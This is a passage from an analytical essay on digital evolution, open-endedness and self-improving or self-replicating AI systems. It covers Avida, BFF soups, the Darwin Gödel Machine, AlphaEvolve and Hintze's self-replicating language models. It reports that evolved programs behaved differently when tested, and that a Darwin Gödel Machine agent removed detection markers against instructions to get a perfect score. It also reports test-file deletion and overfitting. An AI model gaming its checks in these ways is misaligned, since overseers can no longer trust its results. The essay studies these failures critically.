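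### Avida and the value of small steps

Avida, a later system of the same kind, gives its programs other ways to get processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how selection builds an ability that needs many parts.

Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The programs lived on a grid, and each new copy replaced a neighbour or its parent. Copying got one instruction in 400 wrong and sometimes added or dropped an instruction.

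A program could read in strings of 32 bits and output a new one. If the output was the correct result of one of nine logical functions, the system multiplied the program's share of processor time, by 2 for the easiest functions and by 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, and a program must execute it at least five times, in the right combination, to perform EQU. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performed all nine functions would receive 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

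Each population evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions brought a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not favor keeping the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. They tried more genomes than the populations rewarded for all nine functions, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two went unrewarded.

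In one population, the researchers traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. Programs differed from their parents at 344 steps along this line, and EQU appeared at the 111th. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 key instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

The mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had the resulting genome. But when Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation that had occurred one step earlier. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have missed these routes.

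Lenski and colleagues expected readers to complain that rewarding the simpler functions had made the result too easy to reach. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the experiment confirms this. That is a good answer for evolution in general, but it is less reassuring for anyone who expects AI systems in the wild to become more capable through natural selection, because there the intermediate stages would have to be useful without anybody arranging it. Avida lies between natural selection and breeding. Its programs copied themselves and nobody chose which ones reproduced, but the researchers chose which functions to reward and made the rewards enormous. EQU is also a small achievement by the standards of human programming, since the researchers wrote a version by hand in 19 instructions.

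### Programs that slowed down under test

In another study, Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, was examining how digital organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Improvements in their speed of reproduction confused the results, so he wanted to prevent them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

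The population's reproduction rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain what had gone wrong in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The test environment always gave the programs the same input numbers, and some had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those numbers and to reproduce quickly otherwise.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones, so that no program could distinguish the two environments. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Programs now used their random inputs to vary whether they performed the tasks that gave them processor time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test and, if it passed, the same chance of running fast afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the single test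 with tracking of actual reproduction rates along each line of descent, and by deleting any organism, as it ran, that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals playing dead before a predator, but the programs didn't need a goal or any notion of a test to behave this way. The filter deleted fast mutants whose speed showed up in the measurement. Fast mutants whose speed didn't show up survived and left more offspring than the rest, so the filter itself created the selection for passing it. Harris reaches a similar conclusion about deception from assumptions about how traits combine. In Ofria's case, programs that were slow in one setting and fast in another arose by mutation, so nobody had to assume they were possible.

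Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often this problem occurs. But it has enough cases to suggest that the problem is common, and many come from ordinary breeding. One system bred repairs for faulty programs and scored them by the tests they passed. When asked to fix a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment with the same system, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring routine then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

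### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first self-copying programs by hand, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without any. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in their language, BFF, so most bytes in a random program do nothing. The instructions can move two markers along the program, copy a byte from one marker to the other, add or subtract 1, and form loops.

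In each round, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end and runs each pair as one 128-byte program, which can overwrite any part of itself. The system then splits each pair and returns both halves to the soup. It doesn't score the programs, and the number of programs stays constant. But if the first half of a pair happens to contain code that copies that half over the second, the soup gains another copy of it.

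The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of the same text compress far better than random bytes. Self-copiers took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared in round 2,355, but it couldn't tolerate zeros. Zeros spread through the soup, and a different family of self-copiers eventually took over.

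Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested whether the self-copiers were there from the start by chance. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in three. That result was not quite conclusive, because a lone self-copier can easily die out before it spreads, so they also planted a working one in each of 1,000 soups. Of those soups, 22 per cent had a takeover within 128 rounds. Takeovers did not need random mutations. They were about as frequent with mutation switched off, and they happened in roughly half the runs when the researchers also fixed the order in which programs met. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

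Two years later, a team that included some of the same people revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way to recognise a single self-copier before it spread. Their detector lets a program overwrite random bytes five times in a row, along several parallel lines, and checks how much of it reliably survives. They could then count how many programs each method had to try, on average, before it found a self-copier:

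| Source of the programs | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two programs in a pair are 64 bytes apart, so a copy has to move 64 bytes. With that adjustment, drawing programs at random found self-copiers about 53 times as fast as the soup did. Drawing a whole new program changes far more than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried altering only one byte in 200 at a time. With the same mix of bytes, this method needed 1.9 million programs, which was still faster than the soup.

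The comparison slightly favors random drawing, because people who knew what a self-copier needs chose the mix of byte values. When all byte values were equally likely, random drawing was about six times slower than the soup. Still, the result shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions a similar earlier finding by the computer scientist John Koza, who obtained self-copying programs in Lisp by random search. Interaction remains necessary for a takeover, since a self-copier spreads only by overwriting other programs. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how the soup could join copied fragments, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

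How easily self-copiers appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly all of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' runs. They also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. When they planted one of these, it often took over, but none arose unaided in billions of executions. The chance that 25 random bytes match any particular string is about one in 10⁶⁰. An AI agent has a vastly longer genome, so the spontaneous origin of small self-copiers gives no reason to expect self-copying agents to arise from random code, and people would have to build them or build a system that does.

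Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 16-byte programs on a simulated Z80, a commercial microprocessor. The first self-copiers to take over copied their bytes into the neighbouring program a small piece at a time. Later, self-copiers that used the chip's instructions for copying whole stretches of memory often replaced them. This replacement is more relevant to the claim about evolution than the first takeover. It is also some evidence against Ray's doubt that the code of real machines could support much evolution, although the simulation prevented programs from crashing when they tried to access memory outside the pair.

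*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) also starts with random Z80 programs, now 32 bytes long, but gives them mathematical problems to solve. Self-copying and problem-solving both evolved. Compact self-copiers, which left memory free for the task, evolved sooner when programs were under pressure to compute. Penalizing long running times led to programs that ran parts of their code only under certain conditions. When the researchers divided the soup into connected areas with different tasks, solutions to simple tasks helped programs evolve solutions to harder ones. This agrees with Avida's main result, although here the first self-copier arose without anyone writing it.

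### Neural networks in a simulated world

The programs in all these experiments are short lists of instructions, while current AI systems depend on neural networks, whose behaviour is determined by many numerical weights. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues evolved populations of neural networks at Harvard's Kempner Institute without scoring them or setting a goal.

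The agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Each has a small neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights that turns what the agent senses into an action, such as moving, eating or attacking. The agents have no memory and do not learn during their lives. They need water, energy and a building material called biomass, and they die when they run short, when another agent kills them, or eventually when they reach old age. An agent with enough spare biomass can reproduce. Its child appears behind it with a copy of its weights, each changed by a little random noise. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents, and the longest runs covered two million time steps in about ten hours on one high-end Nvidia chip.

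At first the networks were random and the agents mostly wandered aimlessly. In one run, all the agents that started on dry land had died of thirst by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied. Over time, agents evolved that travelled far inland for food and returned to the water. Agents with a compass sense did this much more effectively. Agents that could see the squares around them became better at foraging and attacking than agents that couldn't.

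These behaviours appeared more reliably in large worlds. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the institute's account of the project, describes small worlds in which useful behaviours emerged and then vanished because of early accidents or mutations that spread but did harm in the long run. The theory of drift predicts roughly this for small populations. A few thousand AI agents on rented computers might lose useful behaviours in the same way.

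By Ray's standard, the Kempner agents don't copy themselves, because the simulator makes the copy when an agent chooses the action "reproduce" and has the resources. The copying machinery can't break, improve or be used by a parasite, all of which happened in Tierra. Selection is still natural, because agents that gather and keep more resources leave more offspring without anyone ranking them. So the experiment is good evidence that natural selection can shape the behaviour of neural networks, but it doesn't test whether AI systems could copy themselves without help.

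It also leaves open how far such evolution can go. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, told John that it aimed to learn which conditions particular behaviours need, and that nobody yet knows what it would take to evolve something like a virtual octopus. None of the programs in these experiments comes close to a language model's abilities, and the experiments provide no measured trend that would lead to them.

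Making the networks larger would take far more memory. If 60,000 agents each have 25,000 weights of their own, stored at 16 bits per weight, the whole population fits into about 3 gigabytes, less than the memory of many laptops. With 10 billion weights each, the population would take up 1.2 petabytes, 400,000 times as much.

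## Open-ended evolution: definitions, measures and code-writing systems

Fast selection can still stop producing new adaptations. If each generation of the toy program took a millisecond, the pause could shrink from 7 to zero in seven milliseconds, after which the population would adapt no further.

In the landscape picture, the population has reached a peak, where every small change is either useless or harmful. Reproducing faster does little to help it reach a higher one. Suppose the next higher peak is several specific changes away, each change appears in one offspring in a thousand, and offspring with only some of the changes die. If two changes are needed, one offspring in a million has both, and if three are needed, one in a billion has them all. Reproducing a thousand times as fast therefore makes up for only one extra change. The crossing is easier if offspring with only some of the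 changes survive for a while, as some did in Avida, or if the landscape shifts because the environment or the other inhabitants change.

Most artificial worlds settle into a roughly stable state fairly soon, as Tierra did once its range of program sizes stopped changing. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, holds that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for open-ended evolution, which he defines as a continuous stream of creative solutions.

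### What counts as open-ended

Researchers don't agree on a definition of open-ended evolution. Participants at a 2015 workshop in York concluded that there is more than one interesting kind, and that its visible signs should be kept separate from theories about its causes. One sign is ongoing adaptive novelty, meaning that new adaptations or new kinds of organism keep appearing. Another is growing complexity, either of the organisms or of their interactions.

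The toy program shows why the word "adaptive" matters. Once every n is well below zero, all programs reproduce at the same rate, but n still drifts to values that no earlier program had. The population therefore keeps producing novelty forever without adapting to anything.

Complexity is just as unreliable a measure. Russell Standish defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, and there is an argument that complexity must then grow, because each level of complexity offers a limited number of possibilities. The wandering n fits this argument only in that its growing number of digits makes the programs longer, without making them do anything more. Adaptation also doesn't require growing complexity, since Tierra's parasites adapted by losing nearly half their ancestor's code.

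Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness from the point of view of someone watching the system. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they call a system open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error the observer makes when they have seen everything up to time t and predict the item produced at time T. The two requirements are:

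- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ that is harder to predict, so E ℓ(t, T′) > E ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history makes prediction easier, so E ℓ(t′, T) < E ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

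The definition still seems too broad, because the wandering n satisfies it. The three possible steps of n are equally likely, so if we guess that n will be unchanged after k generations, the expected squared error is 2k/3. This error grows as we predict further ahead and shrinks as we see more of the history, so n meets both requirements.

Hughes and colleagues have a partial answer. They let the observer choose how to measure errors, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. An observer who measures the length of the pause instead of n gets zero every time and finds nothing new. But the verdict then depends mostly on the choice of measure, so two reasonable observers may disagree about the same system.

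Systems can also be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. POET, which evolved terrains together with the agents that had to cross them, would stall once the agents could cross every terrain its encoding could represent.

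By the same definition, today's language models are not open-ended. Developers train them on a fixed body of data, and an observer who had learned that data as well as the model did would eventually find nothing new in its output. However, Hughes and colleagues note that developers regularly retrain models on new data, and that a model might combine ideas endlessly if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

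### Four conditions and a simple self-copier

A definition doesn't explain what makes a system open-ended. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions that they think every open-ended system must meet. They leave open whether the four are enough. The toy program does badly on them:

1. **Individuals must meet some nontrivial requirement before they can reproduce.** On Earth, the requirement is in effect to survive and physically make a copy of oneself, as Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) put it in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. The toy program has to print a working program, which almost no random text would do. But the requirement should also involve dealing with the world, and the computer runs the program and starts its offspring for free. The condition is at best half met.

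2. **New individuals must create new ways to meet the requirement.** Giraffes, for instance, could not have evolved before there were trees. The toy program fails here, because no printout changes what any other program can do.

3. **Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.** The toy program has no senses and makes no decisions, so it fails.

4. **Nothing in principle may limit how large and complex individuals can become.** The toy program's only heritable change is in n. It can gain digits but never a new ability, so it fails this condition too.

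Tierra does better on the second condition, since each kind of host made a new kind of parasite possible, but it still levelled off. Either organisms must create much richer opportunities for one another than they did in Tierra, or the list is missing a condition. An AI agent that had to find its own hardware would probably meet the other three conditions, because it would need real skill to reproduce, it could choose where to go, and its code and notes could grow. It is uncertain whether such agents would keep creating new ways for others to survive.

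Soros and Stanley tested only the second condition. They built Chromaria, a two-dimensional world in which each coloured creature starts at the centre and has one chance to "plant" itself somewhere that roughly matches its colours. Creatures that succeed join a queue and take turns reproducing, so they don't compete directly. At first, creatures can plant only on the world's coloured borders, but planted creatures stay where they are, and others can then plant on them. In the control runs, the creatures couldn't sense one another, so no new places to plant appeared.

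Soros and Stanley ran each version five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions per run. Creatures spread out and diversified in all the standard runs and in none of the control runs. Their paths varied about 3.4 times as much as in the controls in one world and 2.5 times as much in the other. This is good evidence that organisms can open up opportunities for one another, but weaker evidence of open-endedness. More places to plant would make paths more varied even if the creatures gained no new abilities, and 50,000 reproductions are too few to show much about what would happen in the long run.

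### Measuring evolutionary activity

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard looked for a measure that would work on any evolving system. They reasoned that selection tends to remove useless things, so whatever persists is probably useful. They give each component in the population, such as a gene or a whole genotype, a counter that rises while the component is present. Three quantities summarise the system: the number of different components, their average count, and the rate at which new components pass a threshold that useless ones rarely reach. Evolutionary activity is unbounded if new components keep passing the threshold while the number of components or their average count keeps growing.

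Using all three statistics avoids mistaking a stalled population for one that is still evolving. When a population has stopped on a peak, the winning genotype's counter keeps rising, but no new component passes the threshold. To set the threshold, researchers run a neutral "shadow" of the system, with the same births and deaths but with parents chosen at random. The toy program's n drifts just as much in its shadow, so this drift doesn't register as adaptation. The statistics are stricter about drift than the definition of Hughes and colleagues.

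In 1998, Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard compared Echo, John Holland's simulated ecology, with the fossil record of roughly the last half-billion years. Adaptive activity was absent or bounded in Echo but unbounded in the fossil record, because new families of organisms kept appearing and persisting while the number of families grew. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a fossil family is a large group of species while Echo's components were genotypes. Life on Earth also has no neutral shadow, so the researchers had to treat a family's presence in the fossil record as evidence that it was well adapted.

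Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, a world of simulated creatures controlled by neural networks, passed the test. According to Soros and Stanley, it was still the only artificial system to have passed by 2014. They add that critics dispute the assumption that a persistent gene must be beneficial, and that unbounded activity may not amount to an explosion of complexity. They also knew of no scientist who thought any artificial system matched nature's creativity. Later researchers have proposed measuring change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately, which at least shows if any one of them has stalled.

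### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The toy program and Tierra's programs change blindly. A language model can instead read a program, work out what is wrong with it and write a better version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code this way. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests each change instead.

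The system evolves the Python code around a language model, including its tools, prompts and working methods, while the model's weights stay fixed. The first agent could run commands and edit files, but it could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each cycle has four steps.

The **archive** contains every agent that runs and can still edit code, however poorly the agent scores. At the start, it contains only the first agent.

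**Choice of parent.** An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has c working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.12. The weaker but less explored agent is therefore slightly more likely to be chosen.

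**Self-modification.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces the child. The record includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could in principle have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

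The benchmark test starts with ten tasks that check whether the child can still edit code. Children that can't are discarded, and the rest go on to a larger set. In the main experiment, the most promising agents were tested on 200 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop until it produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during evolution, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Part of that difference is probably luck, because choosing the highest of many uncertain scores favours agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

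Comparison runs show which parts of the loop mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the agents barely improved. Self-modification mattered less. When the first agent made every change, so that improved agents never modified themselves, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the evidence that better agents are also better at improving agents. This claim is important, but it rests on few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but report no repeats of the comparison versions.

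Even with a language model designing the changes, nearly half of the mutations in the full system were fatal: 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code. Two agents in the lineage leading to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, much as some of Avida's lineages reached EQU through a harmful mutation. A version that always built on its best agent could not have followed that route.

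Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot beat the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues replaced its original model with two others. They read both sets of results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot gains seem too small to support that.

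The SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost around $22,000, or $275 per new agent. That is far fewer offspring than a typical Tierra or Avida run produces.

In a separate experiment, an agent gamed the score. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received very long inputs, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result instead of running the command. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. Their software inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked the model's own text for copies of the markers, which would reveal an imitation. One agent solved much of the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had removed the markers, against instructions, and left the detector unable to find imitations.

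As in Ofria's experiment, selection favoured whatever passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made such gaming less frequent but didn't prevent it.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite themselves, whereas AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that solve some other problem. A user supplies a first program and an evaluator. The system puts some good programs from its database into a prompt, a language model proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the database can preserve variety by dividing the programs into separate populations, called islands, or by keeping good programs of different kinds, such as programs of different lengths.

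Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, known since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. A program it produced for scheduling work in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. These discoveries are valuable whether or not the process is open-ended.

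People still guide much of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and reward schemes that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The system's loop is a form of breeding, because the evaluator selects which programs to keep, although *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection.

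Researchers have since changed most parts of these systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the AlphaEvolve approach, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it. This is similar to Harris's lineage exponent, which also takes into account generations after the first.

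AlphaEvolve itself is probably the strongest successor in 2026, measured by results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in chip design, databases, genetics and electricity grids, although the company picked the examples and gives no failure rate. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses the system to look for a tighter limit on how fast matrix multiplication can be. Each program starts from the best solution its parent found, so it inherits what its parent achieved as well as its parent's code, which is rare in biology.

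Hyperagents, another 2026 system, allows more self-modification than the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can't edit the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, reports gains in several domains, and calls the result "fully open-ended". That conclusion doesn't follow from any of the definitions above. An editable procedure removes one possible cause of a plateau, but a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing new adaptations or discoveries.

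### How the code-writing systems measure up

The main differences from evolution in nature concern who selects and where the tasks come from:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What offspring inherit | The parent's code, tools and prompts | The parent's code, sometimes also its best solution |
| Who selects | A fixed program, using benchmark scores | A program, using the user's evaluator |
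| Does the language model change during a run? | No | No |
| Does the set of tasks grow? | No | Only if people add problems |

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first of Soros and Stanley's conditions, since an agent must be able to edit code before it can have children. It also roughly meets the fourth, because the agents' code can grow. It fails the second, because a new agent never creates new tasks for the others, and the third, because agents don't choose which tasks they face. It also has a built-in end point, because the rule for choosing parents excludes any agent with a perfect score.

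The system might count as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition for the two weeks it ran, if observers kept finding its agents both surprising and understandable. But a fixed set of tasks limits what selection can reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. POET did this with terrains, but it was limited to the range of terrains it could represent.

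Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of plateaus in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on six mathematical and ten competitive programming tasks. Typically, a run made a big gain and then stopped improving, and most of its effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program. That program was usually only four to six steps away from the first one.

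About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common edits only adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to help. Complexity grew modestly at best. The best programs for mathematical tasks typically ended up a third longer than the originals, while those for competitive programming hardly grew.

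Some of the apparent progress also disappeared on hidden tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues used these tests to rescore the competitive programming runs, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, the public score of a system called ShinkaEvolve had improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. A hundred rounds are too few to show that these systems had stopped improving for good, but the runs look much more like populations approaching a fitness peak than like evolution that keeps producing new inventions.

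### Can informed variation escape a plateau?

Defenders of these systems can reply that plateaus are a problem specific to blind mutation. The calculation for crossing between peaks assumed that the necessary changes happen independently. A language model can make them together because it has learned from human code which changes belong together. Hughes and colleagues add that such a model can judge which results are interesting enough to pursue.

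In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with one that swaps a single passage of text. It changed the tool's description, inputs, checks and underlying code, and wrote tests for the result. Random edits would almost never produce all of these at once. Many later agents built on this change. AlphaEvolve improved on a matrix multiplication method from 1969, which shows that code-writing systems can get past a point where human experts had been stuck for decades.

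The reply is right that informed variation can cross gaps that would stop a blind search, but plateaus still occur, later and in different places. The model's knowledge limits which gaps the search can cross, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model limits their system. The repeated lines in the runs of Pelleriti and colleagues are what we would expect from a model that keeps producing the same ideas.

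A better model can raise the limit, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did for the evolved SWE-bench agent. But it may also make inherited improvements less useful, since Zhang and colleagues note that stronger models often need simpler code around them. Companies currently train the better models. If progress continues because people keep supplying new models and tasks, the open-ended process is AI research as a whole, including the people, rather than the population of agents.

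For the agents to keep improving without people, they would also have to change their own models. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing power. AlphaEvolve has helped in a small way to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind, one of AlphaEvolve's programs cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. People still decided to train Gemini and chose what it would learn from.

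## Experiments with language models that reproduce

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the variants but does not reproduce. For the model to evolve, its descendants would have to be models too. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests several ways this could happen.

Two earlier experiments with small neural networks came close. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. When they also trained such a network to classify images, it became better at classifying and worse at copying itself. Something outside the network still had to turn the weights into a new network and train it. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, therefore trained networks to output the program that trains them, and each program then wrote and started its own offspring. The computer held up to 16 such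 programs and deleted the oldest to make room. Over 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 to 41 seconds, even though nobody scored the programs. But Schmidgall had written the mutations into the program, and they could change only a few settings, such as network size.

Hintze distinguishes five ways for a language model to reproduce. Fine-tuning, which appears in the last row, means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text.

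| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of differences | Cost of one offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy |
| Training from an emitted text | The text | Errors in emitting it | Training a small model |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in emitting the text | Days of computing |
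| Copying, then fine-tuning | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run |

Exact copying produces no variation for selection to act on, so Hintze left it to the researchers who test whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines. He also did not test the last row.

A sixth way needs no new model, because the replicator is a prompt that an existing model copies. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, describes prompts that cause any model receiving them to answer with similar text.

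### A text that trains its own offspring

Hintze's basic design follows von Neumann's scheme. The genome is a text that serves as both a program and training data. A software environment called the box runs the program, which builds a new language model and trains it on the text, so the model learns to recite it. The box then prompts the model, and whatever it outputs becomes the genome of the next generation.

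Mutations come from random sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next character, and the box draws one according to those probabilities, so even a well-trained model sometimes emits a wrong character. This happens less often the more firmly the model has memorised its genome.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network with 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. The samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, a total of 43 out of 60. The other 17 all failed to reproduce. If errors are independent, the error rate u per byte satisfies (1 − u)^1,791 = 43/60, so u is about 0.00019, or one error in roughly 5,400 bytes.

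About 14 of 20 offspring worked, so the lineage was well below Eigen's error threshold. If longer genomes had the same error rate per byte, a program with 20 offspring could persist up to a length of about 16,000 bytes, even if every error were fatal. Fatal errors can't show whether variation is inherited, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One mutant then passed a misspelt word in a comment to all 20 of its children, and one of those children passed it to all 20 of its own offspring.

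An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the genomes and the box and ran the experiments, while Hintze gave it instructions and checked the results. He also asked other models to write a replicator, giving each up to five attempts and an error report after each failure. Five of nine flagship models produced one whose offspring could reproduce in turn. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded. None of the 18 compressed models he ran on local computers, which had up to 30 billion weights, did. Models wrote all these replicators on request, so the replicators don't help to explain how one could arise without a designer.

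Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus infects, and points out that every organism depends on surroundings it didn't make. This fairly answers the objection that the models don't truly reproduce. But the experiment doesn't test independence, because the models never have to obtain or keep a computer. The box supplies the processor time and the training software, prompts each model, and starts each offspring.

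The box also prevents offspring from copying their parent's weights file. Outside the box, a lineage that found a way to copy the file would reproduce faster and more accurately than one that had to train every child from scratch.

Hintze, the manuscript's only author, plans to release the full code when a journal accepts the paper. Until then, other researchers can't easily check the details of the runs.

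### Selection for accuracy and for speed

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze needed mutations that changed it in small steps. He moved settings such as network size into 48 comment lines, which the training program reads and adds up. If an error garbles one of these lines, the program skips it and the setting shifts a little. He also deliberately made the ancestor a poor copier, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

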